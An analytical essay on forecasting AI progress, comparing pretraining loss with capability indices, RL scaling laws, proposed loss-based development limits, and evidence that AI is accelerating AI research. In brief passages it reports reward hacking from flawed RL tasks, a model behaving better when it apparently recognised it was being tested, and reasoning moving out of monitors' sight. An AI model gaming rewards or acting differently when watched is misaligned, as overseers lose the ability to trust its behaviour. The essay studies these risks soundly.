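Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on RL. He compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. The figures below come from an account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

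| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's loss values can't be compared with Anthropic's. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

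GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index is 22 points higher. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.1, that gap raises the expected score from 25% to 75%. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from RL. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its index is 12 points lower.

A forecaster who drew a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have predicted an index of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low. The index also doesn't rise at a constant rate as loss falls. It rose by 3.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but by only about 1.9 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and an index of 176.4.

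So loss alone no longer determines ability. The figures don't separate the effect of RL from that of the extra computation per answer, and they don't show that loss has stopped mattering. The nearly equal losses suggest that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's pretrained model or a closely related one. If so, the comparison shows what heavier RL adds to a given model, but not what better pretraining would have added under the same RL.

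Anthropic's 2026 models give some evidence on that second question. 机器之心 lists both figures for seven of them, four released and three internal:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
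| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by index, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Loss seems to track ability again when all the models come from one company and a period of heavy RL. But these models came out within about six months, and Anthropic was probably improving its RL during that time too, so gains that appear to come from pretraining may have come from later in training.

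### How far to trust the loss figures

The published losses also depend on how OpenAI measured them. They barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

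A change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress in pretraining. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the loss figures may not correct for this. If each new token covered 5% more code, a model that predicted code exactly as well as GPT-4, whose loss was about 0.91, would have a loss of about 0.96 per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, even though it looks almost the same as GPT-4's on the chart.

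The switch came before o1 and o3, so it is much less of a problem when comparing those models with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

### Pachocki's case for a shared limit

OpenAI published its losses as part of Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

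His argument for using loss, as 机器之心 summarises it, is partly that one number reflects a wide range of abilities and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It might signal new abilities that nobody has written a test for. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, so a limit on loss could stop them before the stage of training that may carry the most risk.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki puts GPT-3.5's loss at 0.99 and links a loss of about 0.76 to OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so loss should measure something more basic than skill at step-by-step reasoning.

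The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is too vague to help an evaluator prepare for a particular danger. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company could still use a limit without such a prediction, but it would have little basis for choosing its value.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

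Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to estimate how much compute a lower loss would require. Suppose reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.18, as in the refitted Chinchilla law. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 with the same methods would then take about 14 times as much compute if the floor were 0.6, but only about twice as much if it were 0.3.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports shared measures for controlling the pace of development but sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss, one of which is that it doesn't account for gains from RL. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

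The second, according to 机器之心, is that developers could raise a model's measured loss without making the finished product worse. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the training data drift from the test's. This would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

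His third worry is that a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and more intense RL, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains on thousands of RL tasks, and a mistake in how even one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points in ways nobody intended. He also gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

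He admits that this evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. He replies that the monitoring models will get stronger too.

Loss is still useful for forecasting. He would keep it as an early warning and add an index of ability after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also thinks loss is a much better guide to ability than training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for some American state laws, and he thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in a single training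 run.

### When the objective or the tokenizer changes

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a deliberately silly example of how to game loss. A model could remain very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite on text containing that letter, because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

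An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of about 10⁻¹³, its average loss would rise by about 0.03 in natural-log units, roughly the gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This needn't affect most of the model's work.

Changes made with no intent to game the measure could also distort it. Larsen and colleagues ask what would count as gaming if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in masked words, or if it adopted an unusual tokenizer. Measuring loss per byte would mostly correct for the tokenizer, but not for a new training objective. Kaplan's example is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Such a model might give excellent answers even if its next-token prediction loss was poor or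 not well defined.

Auditors could briefly train such a model on next-token prediction before measuring its loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest a similar method for drawing out abilities that a company has hidden. But some training data might worsen loss in ways that are hard to undo, and auditors would need access to the company's code and data. A developer making private forecasts has no reason to game its own measure, but a new training objective would still be a problem.

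Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent that, and the resulting system could help build even smarter ones. Companies could also keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them, and capabilities might jump quickly if someone then broke or lifted the limit.

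They still favour the proposal, even as a temporary measure, because it would give people more time and others could improve it later. They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing companies, since a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. The unknown floor doesn't trouble them much either, because they want developers to slow down now whatever the floor turns out to be. But this is an argument about policy, and forecasters still need a way to predict what RL will add.

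### Predicting the gains from RL

RL may follow a scaling law of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems held out from training, and C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues found this sigmoid more stable than a power law.

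They used the law to choose among training methods and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Some choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers, mainly changed how quickly the model improved, while others changed the ceiling. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Like an architecture with a steeper scaling curve, a method could also perform worse at first but better later. Allowing longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate.

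In the main check, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

These are good results for a kind of training that had no established scaling law, but the extrapolations are much shorter than in the best pretraining forecasts. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two or three in compute within a single run, while OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores across a factor of a thousand. Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, which is well beyond the range they tested. The law applies to one pretrained model and one set of training problems, so a developer with a new pretrained model would have to start the RL run before forecasting its results.

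### Why short runs can't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster might hope to fit the sigmoid to a much shorter run. The trouble is that a short run says very little about where the curve will level off. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

Here A and C_mid affect the result only through (A − R₀)/C_mid^B. A model with a high ceiling and a late midpoint therefore starts off almost exactly like one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint.

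In this invented example, both models begin with a pass rate of 20% and B is 1. The first model has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate, 60% ceiling | Pass rate, 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

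The models differ by less than one percentage point after 2,000 GPU-hours, which noise could easily hide, but by 30 points after 100,000. More measurements during the first 2,000 hours would help only a little, because the forecaster needs to see the curve begin to bend. By then the model has already gained much of the ability.

Noise remains even in long runs. Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times and estimated a margin of error of ±0.02 on the ceiling.

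### From pretraining loss to performance after RL

The ScaleRL formula has no term for pretraining, so it can't be used to predict whether a lower pretraining loss would lead to a better model after RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question with chess, where it was practical to train many models from scratch. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. After some supervised training on written-out lines of play, they used RL to teach a selection of the models to solve chess puzzles, rewarding them only when every move was correct.

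Most of their RL runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the pass rate it predicts at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The other term adjusts that prediction for using more or less RL compute than C_ref. Its slope, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and depends on the number of parameters, N, and especially on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

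Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after RL, and this correlation strengthened as RL compute increased. The rank correlation between loss and pass rate had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted performance less well before RL began. Models trained on more pretraining data also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

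This is compatible with the figures for GPT-4o and o3. In the chess experiments, every model went through the same RL recipe and the law included the amount of RL, whereas OpenAI greatly increased that amount between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 had a better starting point than o3 but presumably far less RL. A forecaster may therefore be able to keep using pretraining loss after a move to RL, provided the formula also includes the amount of RL and the forecaster knows how much the developer will use.

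Given the models' actual pretraining losses, the law predicted the results of RL runs that Shen and colleagues had left out of the fit. They saw the same pattern in mathematics across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. That makes the pattern less likely to be specific to chess, but the evidence still comes from small models. The main chess sweeps applied RL to only four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. A straight line also has no ceiling, so the law must eventually fail, and the estimated slopes were already too low on easy puzzles that strong models had nearly mastered. Shen and colleagues left the hardest puzzles out of the fit because the models rarely solved them, so the law is little help in predicting when a new ability will first appear.

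Another way to anticipate the effects of RL might be to give the pretrained model many attempts and see what it occasionally gets right. On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, though it also reinforced wrong ones.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, report a similar mixture in language models. On a planning task called BoxNet, the pretrained model solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and after RL on maths it solved 51%. Repeatedly sampling the pretrained model would have identified in advance many of the problems it solved after RL, but not all of them.

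### Outside the trained domain

Dangerous-capability evaluations often involve tasks that differ from those a developer used in RL, so a forecast has to hold outside the trained domain. Cheng and colleagues found forecasts least reliable there. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems, and another copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted scaling laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

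Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both fitted extremely well and were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of RL to show why both shapes should be good approximations over a limited range. They diverge when extrapolated, because the line keeps rising while the sigmoid levels off. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the line, but the scores of the model also trained on code began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated them. A good fit to the first 200 steps therefore did not reliably show which shape to use.

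Predictions held up well for maths benchmarks and for the average over all tests, but were much less reliable for coding and planning, partly because scores on those tasks fluctuated more during training. Khatri and colleagues had tested their fits on problems from the same collection as the training problems. So had Tan and colleagues, who proposed another RL law that combines model size, data and compute. The straight-line trend Meta has reported for its Muse Spark model describes scores in training. All these laws could accurately predict performance on the training tasks and still fail to predict performance on a test of hacking.

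Even the direction of the effect can be hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues gave a Gemma model the same maths training as the Qwen model, and on many tasks outside maths one improved while the other got worse. Even within maths, Khatri and colleagues found that in runs using small batches of problems, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. A developer can reduce the risk by including the dangerous task, or something very like it, among the tests it tracks during RL. It would then have a curve for the dangerous ability, although extrapolating by even a factor of two might not be safe.

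## Whether industry-wide trends continue through a change of paradigm

Forecasting with the scaling laws for RL requires results from early in a run. Outsiders don't have these, so they usually extrapolate trends over release dates instead. That works only if the trend continues through whatever developers invent next.

One view is that an industry-wide trend already accounts for new paradigms, because each is just one of the many improvements to hardware, data and methods that add up to a year's progress. The total varies less, in proportion, than the individual improvements do. If a year brings 100 independent improvements, and the size of each typically varies by as much as its average, the year's total will typically vary by only about 10%.

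The other view is that a few inventions are too big to average out. If one of them adds as much as the other 100 combined, progress doubles that year, and a line fitted to earlier years predicts too little. After a single jump, the old line stays too low by a fixed amount, but if the new paradigm also speeds up progress, the gap grows every year.

### A line drawn before reasoning models

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI fit found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A date estimated from a few noisy scores can easily be off by that much, but the gap is still a reason not to attribute the whole acceleration to reasoning.

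The old trend is a line through the scores of the ten models that set records among non-reasoning models. It stands at about 133 in September 2024 and, rising 6 points a year, reaches about 143 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about 19 points above the line. If the frontier then kept rising at 14 points a year, it would reach about 169 by early December, 23 points above the old line's 146. About 18 of those 23 points come from the steeper slope and the rest from a jump at the start. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score would be 87% at the frontier and 40% on the old line.

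Even this gives the old method an advantage, because five of the ten models came out after the first reasoning models. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had scores for only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table uses Epoch's current scores, which put GPT-4 at 126.2 with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

| Models used for the line | Points per year | Forecast for June 2026 | Shortfall |
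|---|---|---|---|
| Ten non-reasoning models | 6 | 143 | 19 |
| Five models before September 2024 | 2.3 | 133 | 29 |
| The same five, with GPT-4 at 120.8 | 6.9 | 143 | 20 |
| The same five, with GPT-4 at 130.1 | −1.0 | 126 | 36 |

The uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone could change the trend from slightly falling to steeply rising. None of these trend lines comes close to the actual result.

METR's time horizon has also been growing faster, doubling about every three and a half months instead of about every seven, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The doubling times changed by less than 10% when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

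Progress didn't speed up on every measure Epoch AI tested. A single straight line best fitted its index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code in WeirdML and can't use outside tools. Recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions, which may be why the trend didn't change. If so, the speed-up on other measures reflects what developers chose to train for, and a forecaster can't assume that a dangerous ability will speed up too.

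Some of the acceleration may also come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would appear to speed up as their horizons passed through the easier range. This can't explain the growth since then, because Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is far above 30 minutes.

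### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

A second break appears in pretraining. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight segments to the 13 pretraining losses OpenAI has published. The segments meet in February 2026. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For a small change,

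annual fall in loss ≈ a × ln g × (L − E)

where a is the scaling exponent, L the current loss and E the irreducible loss. We can also use this to estimate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce each slope. The table below assumes the exponent of 0.18 from the refitted Chinchilla law, and typical losses of 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
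|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 51 times |

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. By that standard, OpenAI's pretraining progressed very slowly before the break, whichever floor is right, and has progressed exceptionally fast since then only if the floor is high. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from other models and other text, but they suggest that the years of slow progress need explaining as much as the recent months of faster progress.

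### Why the loss might have fallen faster

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offers a single explanation for both periods. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. It could also use the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

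The losses fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Early progress in the fast period was therefore partly a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

AI may also have sped up the research by writing code and running experiments. Both explanations could be true, since AI could have helped OpenAI work through a backlog. They lead to different forecasts, because a backlog runs out, while help from AI should grow as the models improve.

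The third possibility, raised by Toby Ord, is a measurement problem. OpenAI's change of tokenizer in 2024 might have made the first segment too flat, but it can't have caused a fall that began in 2026. The small test set is a more plausible cause of the later fall. If newer training data happened to resemble OpenAI's code more closely, loss on that code would drop faster than loss on text in general.

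The next few models may not show whether AI is speeding up research, because a continued rapid fall in loss could also mean that pretraining is back to normal. An ordinary ninefold increase in effective compute would lower GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 by about 0.15 if the irreducible loss is 0.3, which is almost exactly the new yearly pace, but by only about 0.05 if the irreducible loss is 0.6.

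OpenAI could help by publishing each model's training compute, since a delayed scale-up should appear as a jump in compute. If better methods account for most of the fall, it would help to know when researchers developed them and how much AI contributed. Measuring all 13 models again, in loss per byte, on a larger and more varied set of text would test Ord's explanation.

Other companies' losses would help too. In the figures Kaplan published in December, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 in the two years from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5, then by 0.025 in about five months to an internal model from November. The second decline was roughly four times as fast, so OpenAI's delays may not be the full explanation. But Fable 5.1, two months after Fable 5, improved by only 0.002. Comparing a released model with an internal one also exaggerates the recent pace, because companies finish models some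 time before they release them.

### Loss and ability sped up at different times

In 2024, the capability index began rising faster while OpenAI's loss barely changed. In 2026, the loss began falling faster, but the public indices have shown no matching break. A forecaster who followed only one of these measures would have missed a break in the other.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that loss and benchmark scores may diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmark scores depend on that skill but loss doesn't, so a sharp fall in loss need not produce an equally sharp rise in scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

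Another reason may be that the indices leave out the newest models. One of these indices is METR's MCI, and METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models. Companies can use better models internally for months before outsiders test them.

### Anthropic's acceleration

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

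The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

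Whether Anthropic's scores show a one-time jump or a change in the rate of progress depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the same chart quite well, but warns that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

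*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help from AI it would take to double the growth rate of effective compute. If training compute and better methods normally each supply half of that growth, and training compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from better methods has to triple. Cotra's own range is two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up methods by a factor of x takes x² times as much labour, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so the figure by now might be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold boost from internal models.

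The estimate depends heavily on that simple model, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence. Still, forecasters can watch whether AI's contribution keeps growing. It would have to grow just to hold the new pace, because Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If AI assistance stopped improving, the trend should bend back down.

### One break for the industry or one for each developer

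By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. If AI assistance automatically accelerated progress, we would expect some sign of it at Google DeepMind too. However, the companies may use AI differently, and their internal indices may not measure the same things.

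nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, has since proposed that each laboratory had one break at a different time. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, because OpenAI's reasoning models overtook everyone else's and set the frontier for a while. Anthropic's trend didn't change that year. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. nostalgebraist asks why this second break shouldn't simply be large-scale RL for reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody credited OpenAI's break to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024.

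Scores from Epoch AI give some support to this. The table compares the first and last models in each period:

| Developer | Earlier period | Points per year | Later period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to September 2025 | 12 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |
| Google | May 2024 to March 2025 | 20 | March 2025 to February 2026 | 11 |

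Anthropic's pace shows a break in late 2025. Google's shows no acceleration, though its figures stop before Gemini 4. The estimated size of OpenAI's break is unreliable because GPT-4's score is uncertain. Rates calculated from two models are also much noisier than a fitted trend.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why it has lasted, and most of the evidence that might settle the question is redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is a delayed effect of a known paradigm, and we shouldn't expect another doubling just because the models keep improving. Further acceleration is more likely if METR is right, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year.

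The industry's best score can start rising faster even when no developer speeds up. Suppose one developer's best model scores 130 and improves by 6 points a year, while another's scores 120 and improves by 12. The second developer takes the lead after 20 months, and the industry's best score then rises twice as fast as before. To predict this, a forecaster would have to track each developer separately rather than only the record scores.

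### What a forecaster could have known

In the summer of 2024, the public scores showed no sign of a coming doubling. Staff at OpenAI knew about the reasoning models before outsiders did, but they too would have had to guess how much progress the new method would bring and how quickly competitors would copy it.

The 2026 fall in loss was partly foreseeable. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining, so an outsider could have expected it to catch up somewhat once it succeeded. But OpenAI didn't publish its losses until November, so outsiders had no curve to extrapolate. Anthropic's pace surprised even close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

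The record is also too short to show how often trends break. Epoch's frontier data cover about three and a half years and contain one clear break. The change in METR's time horizon isn't an independent second example, because it involves many of the same models and happened at about the same time. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, one in three and a half years gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.007 to 1.6 breaks a year. The chance of at least one more within two years could then be from about 1% to 96%.

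Forecasters can narrow that range if they know what companies are working on, but they still have to allow for progress to speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once RL used a sizeable share of compute, though the index showed no slowdown through June 2026. If the current trend continues from Fable 5's score, the index will reach about 190 in June 2028. A return to 6 points a year would give about 174, and an immediate doubling to 28 points a year would give about 218. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 190 and a slope of 0.1, the expected scores in these three cases would be 50%, 17% and 94%, respectively.
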